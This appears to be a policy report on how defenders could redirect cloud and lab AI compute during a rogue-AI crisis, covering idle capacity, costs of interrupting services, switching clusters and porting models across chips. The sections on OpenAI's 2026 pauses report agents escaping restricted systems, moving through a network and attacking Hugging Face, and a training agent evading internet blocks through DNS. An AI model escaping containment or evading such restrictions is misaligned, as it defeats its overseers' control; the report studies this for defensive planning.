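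Customers also reserve chips for emergencies and sudden peaks in demand. Ant Group had about 3,000 GPUs, in addition to the 1,100, assigned to services that received no valid requests. It kept them ready in case it needed to return to an earlier version of a model or run more tests. These might be the easiest chips to obtain in a crisis, because no user would notice their absence. However, only the people responsible for each service know whether it is safe to remove.

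Idle chips can be too scattered for large jobs to use, a problem called fragmentation. For example, an eight-GPU server with two GPUs in use cannot take a job that needs all eight. At Alibaba, 28% of idle GPUs were unusable for a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 processor cores in one server, compared with only 5% for a job that needed one GPU and eight cores. Large jobs are even harder to place if all their chips must share one network switch. Alibaba had enough idle A100s for eight jobs of 128 GPUs each, but no single switch connected enough of them for even one such job.

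Operators can move existing jobs to group free chips together. Alibaba's software can plan these moves in under two minutes, but its customers have marked 40% of tasks as too important to move. Scattered free chips would be less of a problem for defenders running many copies of a model that fits on one server than for defenders training a new model.

A training job that uses thousands of chips usually stops when one of them fails, so operators may keep spare machines ready as replacements. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators held 2% in reserve, defenders could borrow those 2,000 without stopping the training job, but the next failure could then stop it for longer.

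At least a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was in chips still waiting for installation or power. Such chips will not help in a crisis that lasts days. Companies are trying to put chips into use sooner. Microsoft cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly 20% in its largest regions in early 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

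### What a cloud company means by a shortage

In the same April report, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand exceeded available capacity and that the company expected to remain short through 2026. In July, Microsoft said customers used new AI capacity almost as soon as it was ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's $41B AI spending drives Azure growth and beats expectations*. By October, Azure, its cloud business, was growing by 48% a year, though NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reported that a lack of computing power had held it back for years. Some capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies also arrived late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

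Executives have a reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but Microsoft's sales growth and the rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 support the claim that Microsoft has few chips left to rent out. Its customers might still leave rented chips idle for part of the day, as Alibaba's customers do.

Owners also have a strong incentive to find work for unsold chips. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that building a data center with H100s costs about $45,000 per GPU. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, and electricity adds only about 5%. Switching off an idle chip therefore saves very little, so owners try to run their data centers near full capacity around the clock.

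Better software doesn't leave chips free for long either. Microsoft said in April that its most-used models could now handle 40% more requests on the same hardware. The same number of requests would therefore need 29% fewer chips. But Hood said in July that such gains quickly turn into revenue, which suggests that Microsoft uses the freed chips to serve more customers.

### How much defenders could take without displacing anyone

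The 7% of GPUs without a job at Alibaba is probably the best starting point. If defenders needed whole servers and fragmentation ruled out 28% of those idle GPUs, about 5% of all GPUs would remain. American cloud companies could have less idle capacity, since they report a severe shortage, or more, if they hold many spares. Nobody outside the companies can check, so 5% is a rough guess.

The larger figures from Tencent and Ant Group should not be added to this. Tencent's batch jobs already fill the gaps that its software found, just as Alibaba's spot jobs fill most of the reservations that customers release. As more operators install such software, they will have less idle capacity and more work that they can interrupt. Defenders could replace the batch jobs with their search for software flaws while the main service kept running, but whoever was running those jobs would lose the capacity.

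The toy mobilization assumed that owners could release 20% of the compute that defenders could direct. Alibaba could raise its available share to 32% by stopping all its spot jobs. Defenders would get much less if they used only vacant chips. If 5% of running chips are vacant and four fifths of the chips sold are running, r(t) is 0.04 instead of 0.2. With the other shares unchanged, defenders would apply 0.2 units of compute, or 40,000 H100e, and the rogue AI in the earlier example would match them after one day. But defenders could get vacant chips soonest, so they could start work on those while owners decided which customers to interrupt.

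## What is lost when commercial AI work is displaced

Once defenders have taken the idle chips, they can get more only by stopping other work. Society then loses the value of that work, and stopping it can harm people who depend on it without knowing. For example, a hospital patient who has no contract with a cloud company could suffer if the company stopped running a model that helps doctors read scans.

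Rent measures only part of this cost. The customers most willing to give up their chips probably value them at little more than the rent, while other customers value theirs more. Taking 200,000 H100e from the most willing customers might therefore cost them not much more than the rent, which is $288 million a month at the earlier price of $2 an hour. Taking the same number at random could cost many times as much, and neither figure would include the harm to the patient.

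### Ranking workloads by the cost of interruption

Nobody seems to have measured these costs side by side, so the order below, from cheapest to most costly, is a rough judgment.

| Workload | After an hour | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and experiments | A little repeated work | Later model releases |
| Batch processing, such as sorting old documents | Almost nothing | Missed deadlines |
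| Choosing advertisements and videos | Lost revenue, little harm to users | Large losses for owners and advertisers |
| Consumer chat | Inconvenience for most users | Lost customers, people without help they rely on |
| Coding agents | Developers do something else | Delayed software, including security repairs |
| AI in banks and logistics | Possibly blocked payments or late deliveries | Serious losses unless staff can take over |
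| AI in hospitals, power grids and security monitoring | Possible injuries, blackouts or unnoticed break-ins | The same risks, reduced if staff have adapted |

Which losses matter most can depend on how long the interruption lasts. A bank may be able to finish a risk report an hour late but not a week late. It also matters whether anyone can make up the lost work. A training job can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, but restarting a monitoring model won't prevent a break-in that happened while it was off.

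Owners may rank the same work differently. If Meta replaced its recommender systems with simpler programs for a few weeks, users would see less interesting videos and Meta could lose a lot of advertising revenue. A small company that sells scan-reading software to hospitals might pay its cloud provider very little, so a provider choosing which customers to interrupt under a rated order would have a commercial reason to interrupt that company before customers that pay more.

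### How far critical services depend on AI

Counting AI users reveals little about how much they depend on AI. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US government, in which a model's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. It also says that 60% of US critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but that figure comes from a cybersecurity vendor's survey, and adoption could mean anything from an office chatbot to a model that controls pumps. The federal government requires cloud companies that handle its high-impact work to provide backup capacity, but the requirement doesn't cover privately run infrastructure.

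Interruptions to AI services are better evidence of what would be lost. Lin Pengkai, an accounting professor in Singapore, and two colleagues studied eight ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock trading hours in 2023 and lasted two hours on average. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by about 10%. The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place trades. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a 5.6% fall in trading by individual investors during outages. Investors evidently use AI, but the markets kept working, and a drop in trading is not necessarily harmful.

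Programmers also coped when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Both the Italian and the stock market results mainly concern people who consulted a chatbot. Companies now give whole tasks to agents, so an interruption would probably be more disruptive today. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* reports that some developers put off coding altogether when Claude failed for parts of two days.

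Users are accustomed to short interruptions. ChatGPT was down for 8 hours and Claude for 13 in the 90 days to early September 2026 (Zahn, 2026, *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*). A critical service that relied on either model without a fallback would probably have failed several times already. But the fallback may be another company's model. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, and as Ticong (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, switching models does little good when several fail at once. If defenders took inference capacity from every provider at once, they could disable the fallbacks along with the main services.

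### Cloud outages as natural experiments

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began when two automated programs interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of a widely used database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted 14.5 hours because systems that relied on the database had fallen behind, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Virtual machines already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones for much of that time. The outage affected about 70,000 organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025).

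Estimates of the losses from the AWS outage vary widely. Parametrix, which sells cloud monitoring and insurance, put the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Two days after the outage, it had told Artemis, an insurance news site, that the worldwide cost might be in the billions. CyberCube, a risk analysis company, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports that the likely figure was about $40 million.

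Insured losses leave out most of the harm. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026) explains that some policies cover only malicious attacks, and that customers have to prove their income was lost, not just delayed. Many policies also exclude the first four hours of an outage for small companies, and the first 12 hours or more for large ones. An outage that stopped a large bank's payments for eight hours might therefore not appear in the insurance figures.

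Something like that happened on 20 October 2026, when a power failure hit one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region. Most services were back within six hours, according to Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), or about eight, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed. Companies can spread their work across zones to survive such a failure, but some important services evidently had not managed to.

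The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reported that some British hospitals rescheduled procedures and New Zealand stopped processing visas. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that British police forces could not receive online crime reports. Estimates of insured losses ran from $300 million to $700 million, but finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026) put the possible damage to the world economy at several billion dollars.

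These cases probably overstate the harm from taking accelerators for a few hours. Amazon's database and Microsoft's email run mainly on ordinary processors, which defenders could leave alone. Operators could also choose which work to stop, whereas an outage stops whatever depends on the broken part. On the other hand, each outage lasted about a day, and defenders might keep accelerators for weeks. Patients can wait a day for a rescheduled procedure more easily than a month.

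The outages also show how removing some capacity can disable far more. Microsoft's outage started when it moved Teams traffic onto a group of servers that already had nearly 14% of its capacity out of service. This exposed a software defect, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were not responding.

Overload can spread even without a defect. Suppose 100 servers are each running at 80% of capacity. If the operator removes 14, the other 86 will run at 93%. If it removes 25, the remaining 75 would have to run at 107%. Some would fail, leaving more work for the rest. An operator should therefore reduce the number of requests before removing machines. After an outage, Amazon decided to limit how much capacity one of its automated systems could remove when machines appeared to be failing. A scheme for displacing commercial work could use a similar limit.

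### When defenders lose their own tools

Many defenders would be customers of the companies whose chips they wanted. At various points in the Microsoft outage, companies lost Defender, which screens for attacks, and Intune, which administrators use to manage employees' devices, according to ABC Money's *Microsoft global outage hits 74 countries, stock barely blinks* (2026). In the Amazon outage, customers could not file support requests for almost three hours, and Amazon's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before continuing the recovery.

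The dependence can run through several companies. Business Today's *After ‘Black October’ comes ‘Blackout November’* reported that when Microsoft 365 failed, features that connect Claude and OpenAI's products to it also had problems. A hospital's security team might use a monitoring service that sends suspicious records to an AI laboratory's model, which runs on a cloud company's chips. The cloud company would see only the laboratory's job, not the hospital's reliance on it.

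Taking chips from coding agents could be especially counterproductive. Suppose defenders' models find 100 software flaws a day, and the companies responsible for the software can repair 80 a day with coding agents but only 30 without them. Stopping the agents would make the backlog grow by 70 flaws a day instead of 20. Companies racing to fix flaws that AI tools have found also risk causing new glitches, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Defenders would therefore need enough capacity to test repairs as well as write them.

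### An order of displacement

Electricity companies face a similar problem when demand exceeds supply. They cut off neighborhoods in turn, so that no area is without power for long, and try to spare lines that serve hospitals. To do this, they need to know what each line supplies. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities cut power to some of the gas facilities that fueled power plants, partly because the owners had not registered them as critical. Taking chips from a security company's monitoring model would be a similar mistake.

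For compute, operators could free chips in this order:

1. Vacant chips and spares that nobody needs immediately.
2. Training runs and research experiments.
3. Batch jobs with distant deadlines, and recommender systems that simpler programs can replace.
4. Consumer chat.
5. Coding agents, except those writing or testing security repairs.

Services on a protected list would keep their chips throughout the crisis. Operators already make some choices like this. When Amazon ran short of capacity for Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on request, it slowed background tasks to protect requests that people were waiting on. Google restored existing workloads in London before it reliably accepted new ones, according to IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026).

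Operators could also reduce a service without stopping it. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 units of compute, 60 of them for people who don't pay. Moving those people to a model that needs a third as much compute would free 40 units, and everyone could still get answers. Laboratories could probably treat consumer chat separately from the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses their models. The two can fail separately. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) describes an April 2026 outage in which the API recovered while people still could not log in to the chat service.

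Deciding what belongs on the protected list is harder. An operator can usually see which customer holds a chip and how busy the chip is. To rank the work, it would also need to know who relies on the output, how soon an interruption would hurt them, and whether they have a fallback that runs somewhere else. Customers may not know this themselves. After the Google outage, Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff, who ran a 2024 exercise on the US government's dependence on dominant technology products, recommended that agencies first find out where such dependence exists.

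Customers could register critical uses in advance, as organizations already do for telephone lines that need priority repair. An AI laboratory could give a hospital software company a separate account for urgent work, so the cloud company could protect those requests without reading them. But every customer would have a reason to call its work critical. To discourage exaggerated claims, operators could charge more for protection and regulators could check a sample. British financial regulators are well placed to start, because in July 2026 they gained powers to oversee the local arms of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Google Cloud outage*, a repost of a newspaper's live blog. They could ask these companies to include a sudden loss of accelerators in their stress tests.

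During a crisis, operators could look for users whose dependence was never registered. They could start by withdrawing a few chips and watching for complaints. A ten-minute test would be too short, because the stock market took about 30 minutes to react to ChatGPT outages. Even a longer daytime test would miss a hospital system that only needs its model at night.

### How much research compute could absorb

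The strongest reason to redirect training and research first is how much compute they use. The five US developers with the most compute had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If each devoted half to research and development, as OpenAI did, that would be about 3 million H100e, or between a fifth and a quarter of the AI compute then running. Few people outside these companies depend on an experiment from hour to hour. A pause would delay new models, just as the 2020 mobilization delayed other science, but OpenAI accepted such delays when it paused some training in 2026. Some experiments test the safety of models or improve their ability to find software flaws, so the developers should keep those running.

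The toy mobilization would fit within this research compute. To apply 200,000 H100e to defense, it released 2 million from their previous work, about two thirds of the 3 million. The opportunity cost includes all 2 million. Renting them for 30 days at $2 an hour each would cost $2.9 billion, nine tenths of it for chips that did nothing for the defense.

Hidden dependence is therefore a weak argument against pausing research at a few laboratories, but a strong one against taking chips from cloud companies with thousands of tenants. Defenders who needed more than about 3 million H100e, or who could not use the laboratories' chips, would have to interrupt services whose users nobody had fully identified. They could delay those interruptions by requesting chips only as fast as they could use them. If owners first checked which chips could run the software, and defenders then requested 50,000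 H100e at a time, each batch could be in use before the next customer lost service.

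## How fast a cluster can be stopped and given new work

After an owner agrees to release a batch of chips, switching them to defensive work takes ten steps: decide to stop the old job, notify its users, save its state, stop it, wipe the machines, change the network and access rules, install the new software, load the model's weights, test the result and start the new job. Large companies have automated many of these steps, and several take minutes or less. The slowest usually depend on people's judgment, such as deciding whether to stop the old job and whether the machines are safe to use again.

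### Deciding to stop

A company can be slow to stop work even on machines it fully controls. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff judged that they did not need to stop the evaluation (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 20 July, 23 days after the alert, OpenAI discovered the swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

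OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted in August. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet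 curbs* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts, and staff had to stop only one run, on the company's own machines.

### Warning the users

Customers who rent interruptible cloud machines already accept short notice. Amazon normally gives two minutes' warning before it takes back a Spot machine, and Google and Microsoft give about 30 seconds. Programs on Borg, the system that runs Google's internal software, can request a warning before a more important job displaces them. In a 2015 paper, Google's engineers wrote that the warning arrived about 80% of the time.

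Companies can also sell different degrees of protection. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduling service with three levels for training jobs. In its illustrative figures, a Premium job gets at least 95% of the GPU time it would have on dedicated machines, and a Standard job at least 70%, so a job that needs 100 hours could take up to 143 hours at the Standard level. Basic jobs get whatever is left, with no guarantee. If defenders took machines for weeks, they would break the Premium and Standard guarantees.

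Schedulers are usually designed to interrupt jobs as little as possible. The one in *GFS* (2025), for example, protects high-priority jobs while minimizing interruptions to spot jobs.

### Saving the old job's state

Suppose a training job runs on 100,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. If the operator kills the job without warning, the last checkpoint will be 15 minutes old on average, so the job loses 100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 accelerator-hours of work, worth $50,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. Renting the same accelerators for a month would cost $144 million, so the lost work is a minor part of the cost of a long interruption.

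The operator could instead wait for the next checkpoint. *SAKURAONE* (2026) suggests this for clusters where long training jobs hold most of the GPUs for days or weeks while short jobs wait. The training job would lose no work, but the defenders would wait 15 minutes on average and lose 25,000 accelerator-hours. Killing the job at once would make sense if the defensive software were ready to start. Otherwise, it would make sense to wait for the checkpoint.

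Operators can often avoid this choice by saving a checkpoint on demand. Microsoft's Singularity pauses all parts of a job at a consistent point, saves their state, uploads it to storage, downloads it onto other machines and resumes the job exactly where it stopped. Shukla and colleagues timed the whole move for several models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Total time | Time spent on upload and download |
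|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet (images) | 24 million | 16 | 28 seconds | 7 seconds |
| BERT (text) | 109 million | 16 | 36 seconds | 17 seconds |
| GPT-2 (text) | 1.8 billion | 32 | 72 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Internal Microsoft model (text) | 8 billion | 32 | 141 seconds | 98 seconds |

Defenders could start once the old job was saved, before it had resumed elsewhere. If saving took half the total time of the move, the largest of these models would need about 70 seconds. That fits within Amazon's two-minute warning but not within a 30-second one.

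The models are tiny by current standards, but saving a much larger one doesn't have to take much longer. Many accelerators in a training job hold copies of the same state, and the system has to save only one copy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the saved GPU state was 162 gigabytes, or about 20 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 20 terabytes to save. Storage that accepts one terabyte a second could save that in 20 seconds.

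Some jobs cannot save their own state. Shukla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most training jobs couldn't, which is why Singularity saves it for them. Shi and colleagues point out that training can tolerate minutes of interruption, while a model serving users has to be back within seconds and may be handling requests that cannot be run again. The operator should therefore let current requests finish before stopping the service.

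### Stopping the right jobs

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's scheduler of the same name keeps 98% of its GPUs allocated, so a new job often has to displace an old one. The scheduler considers the lowest-priority jobs first, tries to stop as few as possible, and saves a checkpoint before it stops them. Even in the slowest region, it takes about 5.5 milliseconds to decide where to put a job that displaces others. It handles tens of thousands of jobs a day, and the average job is interrupted once.

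*Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a newer example, a cluster where 32,256 GPU jobs started in January 2026, or one every 83 seconds. Schedulers in such clusters typically make decisions about once a minute. In clusters that run both training and inference, inference jobs can take machines from training jobs to keep response times short. A defensive job could take them in the same way.

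Waiting for jobs to finish avoids interrupting them but leaves machines idle. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulates this using records of real jobs. At 18:00, the scheduler is notified that a large training job will arrive at 22:00 and begins reserving more than 1,200 servers for it. The share of servers in use then falls from 90% to below 50%. Operators have to manually stop any other jobs still running on the reserved servers when the large job arrives.

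### Clearing the machines

The defenders should not be able to read the old tenant's data and model weights, and a hidden copy of the rogue AI must not survive the switch. There seem to be no published times for clearing a whole AI cluster, but we can make a rough estimate. An accelerator can overwrite its own memory in less than a second. A 4-terabyte drive that writes 4 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes to overwrite, and all the drives in a cluster can do this at once. If the drives encrypt their contents, the operator can make the data unreadable within seconds by destroying the keys.

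Neither method removes malicious code from a server's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. If defenders suspected that the rogue AI had reached the firmware, they would have to check or replace it, which could take much longer. Before wiping the local drives, the operator must copy off any checkpoints stored there.

Next, the operator has to shut out the old users, let the new ones in, and change which other machines the cluster can contact. Software can apply these changes in minutes, but OpenAI's September incident shows how easily people can overlook a gap. The company had blocked the agent's direct internet access, but the agent could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. It sent its questions to the chatbot through DNS. A crisis team that rewrote the rules for a whole cluster in an hour could make a similar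 mistake.

### Installing software and loading the model

Servers usually run AI software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. MAST takes 150 seconds to obtain and set up the containers for a typical job, and 449 seconds or less for 99% of jobs. For the largest language model jobs, this can take ten minutes or longer. Borg was faster with Google's ordinary programs. In the 2015 paper, its median time from submitting a job to running it was about 25 seconds, and installing software packages took about 80% of that.

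A search for software flaws could begin on each server as soon as that server was ready, because the copies of the model work independently, whereas a training job can't start until all its servers are ready. These times also assume that engineers have already adapted the defensive software to the chips.

Loading the weights can take much longer if every machine fetches them from the same place. Suppose defenders want to run a 1-terabyte model on 10,000 machines, each with several accelerators. If the storage system delivers one terabyte a second, sending all 10,000 terabytes takes about 2.8 hours. Serving the machines in small groups gives half of them the model after 1.4 hours, whereas serving them all at once makes every machine wait the full 2.8 hours.

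The machines can avoid most of the wait by passing copies to one another. Meta's AI servers have ordinary network connections that total 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so one server can send a one-terabyte model to another in 20 seconds. At full speed, the storage system can send the model to 20 machines in the first 20 seconds. Every machine with a copy then sends one to a machine without it, so the number of copies doubles every 20 seconds. Nine doublings make 10,240 copies, enough for all 10,000 machines to have the model after 200 seconds.

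This is much faster because each machine that receives the model can then help send it to the others, while the storage system alone delivers a fixed one terabyte a second. Congestion and broken machines would slow the transfer, but it should still take minutes. Microsoft was developing direct transfers between machines for Singularity for a similar reason, since uploads and downloads took up more than half the time needed to move most models.

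The weights and any data the work requires must first reach the site. At Meta, copying very large training datasets between regions could take hours, but the company copied data in advance, so fewer than 0.1% of jobs usually had to wait for it. Defenders searching for software flaws would have less to copy, because the source code of most programs is much smaller than a training dataset.

### Testing, and OpenAI's pauses

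An experienced team could probably check in less than an hour whether the chips work and whether the model finds a few flaws that the defenders already know about. Establishing that a capable agent cannot escape from the machines takes much longer, and the best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI's two pauses in 2026.

Immediately after discovering the July attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then checked the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, four weeks after the discovery, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The largest planned training run was also on hold, but smaller runs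 and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The company announced the wider pause only on 25 September, so the wider pause may have been several days shorter.

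OpenAI used some of this time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This may be the closest public example of a laboratory using its own machines for the kind of work defenders would need. But OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how many accelerators the agents used or how soon they started.

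The pauses therefore show how fast work can stop, but leave open how long it takes to start other work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety in August, but those resources could have been mainly staff. Some of the accelerators may have stood idle, and others may have gone back to ordinary research.

The pauses also suggest that defenders could get chips long before they could safely run their most capable agents on them. OpenAI took days or weeks to secure systems that its own engineers had built. Defenders could start sooner with weaker models, or with models that can read code but not run it, and move on to stronger agents after more testing. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and defensive work could get the same priority.

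Monitoring the agents takes compute too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If defenders monitored 200,000 H100e of agents in the same way, they would need about 40,000 more H100e.

### An owner's own cluster and a tenant's machines

An owner that switches its own cluster can skip or shorten many steps. The table combines the measurements above with rough estimates for steps that nobody seems to have timed, and leaves out any wait for legal authority.

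| Step | Owner switching its own cluster | Outsider taking over a tenant's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 30 minutes under OpenAI's rule, 2.5 hours in September | Hours or days, since several organizations must agree |
| Notify | Minutes for internal users | 30 seconds to 2 minutes for interruptible machines, up to months under other contracts |
| Save and stop | Seconds to 15 minutes | The same if the tenant cooperates |
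| Wipe | Often unnecessary | Seconds to 17 minutes |
| Change network and access | Minutes if the existing rules are suitable | Hours or days |
| Install software | 2.5 to 10 minutes | The same if the software is ready for the site |
| Load weights | 3 minutes to 2.8 hours | The same, plus the time to get the weights to the site |
| Test and start | Under an hour for familiar software, days for new agents | Days |

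An owner with tested software could probably finish the switch within one or two hours of deciding to make it, if its machines passed the weights to one another. In the earlier example, stopping the old jobs took one day and installing the software took two. That now looks pessimistic for a well-prepared laboratory, though it may be optimistic for an outsider.

Laboratories already make part of this switch when a new product attracts more users than expected. After OpenAI released an image generator in March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had borrowed capacity from research to keep up with demand. Such a shift is easier than a defensive mobilization because the company already has the software and doesn't have to check its machines for hidden copies of a rogue AI.

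An outsider also depends on the tenant, who may not want to help and may be the only one who knows how to save its jobs properly or which are safe to stop. Colossus 1 took one to two months to change hands even though both companies wanted the deal, so the few minutes a scheduler needs are a poor estimate of how long this kind of handover would take.

Outsiders could avoid most of the delay by leaving the tenant in charge of the cluster and sending requests to a model the tenant already runs. They could start using this capacity within minutes of an agreement, while engineers prepared other clusters for software the tenant was not already running.

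## Which chips and software can be used interchangeably

Engineers can prepare another cluster within hours if their software already runs on its kind of chip. If not, they may first have to rewrite parts of the software. The mix of chips that owners release therefore affects f(t), the share of released compute that can run the defensive software. In the toy mobilization, this share was set at 0.5.

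### Shares by chip family

Epoch AI estimates sales of each chip model by quarter. The table sums these estimates, in H100e, from 2022 to about October 2025. Its shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

| Chip family | Share of all sales | Share in last quarter of 2025 | Main generations, as shares of all sales |
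|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 66% | Blackwell 35%, Hopper 26% |
| Google TPU | 17% | 22% | v6e 12%, v5 4%, v7 1% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | Trainium2 9% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% | MI300X 4% |
| Huawei | 4% | 3% | Ascend 910C 3% |

Amazon's 10% is probably too high. It is based on 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon had disclosed only 1.4 million in operation by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some of the others may have been waiting for installation. The TPU share has probably risen since then, given Broadcom's large shipments in 2026.

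Owners have very different mixes of chips. TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, while Nvidia chips provide most of the compute at the other four large US hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips. Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet by power at the end of 2025.

If only Google released compute, f(t) would be about 0.2 for a defenders' model that runs only on Nvidia chips. If the five best-supplied US developers released all the compute they use, the model could run on most of the compute at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which together have 55% of the total, and on a minority of Anthropic's. The toy value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for a model that nobody has adapted to other chips.

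### Moving a model from Nvidia chips to TPUs or Trainium

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and runs on H100s. Its weights are in FP8, a number format that uses one byte per parameter, so they take up one terabyte.

The engineers first have to work out how many of the new chips they need to hold one copy of the model's weights. The table's last column shows how many copies would fit on 200,000 H100e of each chip. Real systems hold fewer because they also need memory for requests in progress.

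| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Chips per copy | Copies on 200,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 13 | 15,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 180 | 6 | 13,000 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 | 32 | 7,000 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 96 | 11 | 27,000 |

Trainium2 could hold four times as many copies as the TPU v6e, although both rows have the same nominal compute. The extra copies would not produce four times as many answers, because each copy would have less compute.

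Next, the engineers have to check whether the chip supports the model's number format. The TPU v6e does its fast 8-bit arithmetic on integers and does not support FP8. The H100e measure does not reflect this difference because it counts either kind of 8-bit operation. The engineers could convert FP8 weights to integers, which might make the model less accurate, or to a 16-bit format, which would double the memory needed and halve the chip's peak speed. Trainium2 and the newer TPU v7 support FP8.

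They must also divide the model differently. An H100 server links eight chips by a fast network, and a Trainium2 server links 16. Each TPU v6e connects directly to its neighbors in a grid of up to 256 chips. A division that keeps most traffic on fast links in one system may send it over slow links in another.

Most of the model's code describes mathematical operations without specifying a chip. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, and Google and Amazon each provide one for their own chips. But the parts that take the most time usually depend on kernels, small programs that each run one operation on an accelerator. Nvidia specialists write many of these by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and neither Google's TPUs nor Amazon's Trainium chips can run them. Engineers moving the model to those chips have to write new kernels or accept whatever speed the compiler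 achieves. They may also have to adapt the serving software, which groups users' requests and stores intermediate results.

Finally, they have to test the new version. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so even a correct version will not give identical results. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on four makes of chip. The model's measured error differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the make, and the paper treated anything below 1.5% as acceptable. A more useful test for defenders would be to give both versions the same programs with known flaws and compare how many flaws each finds.

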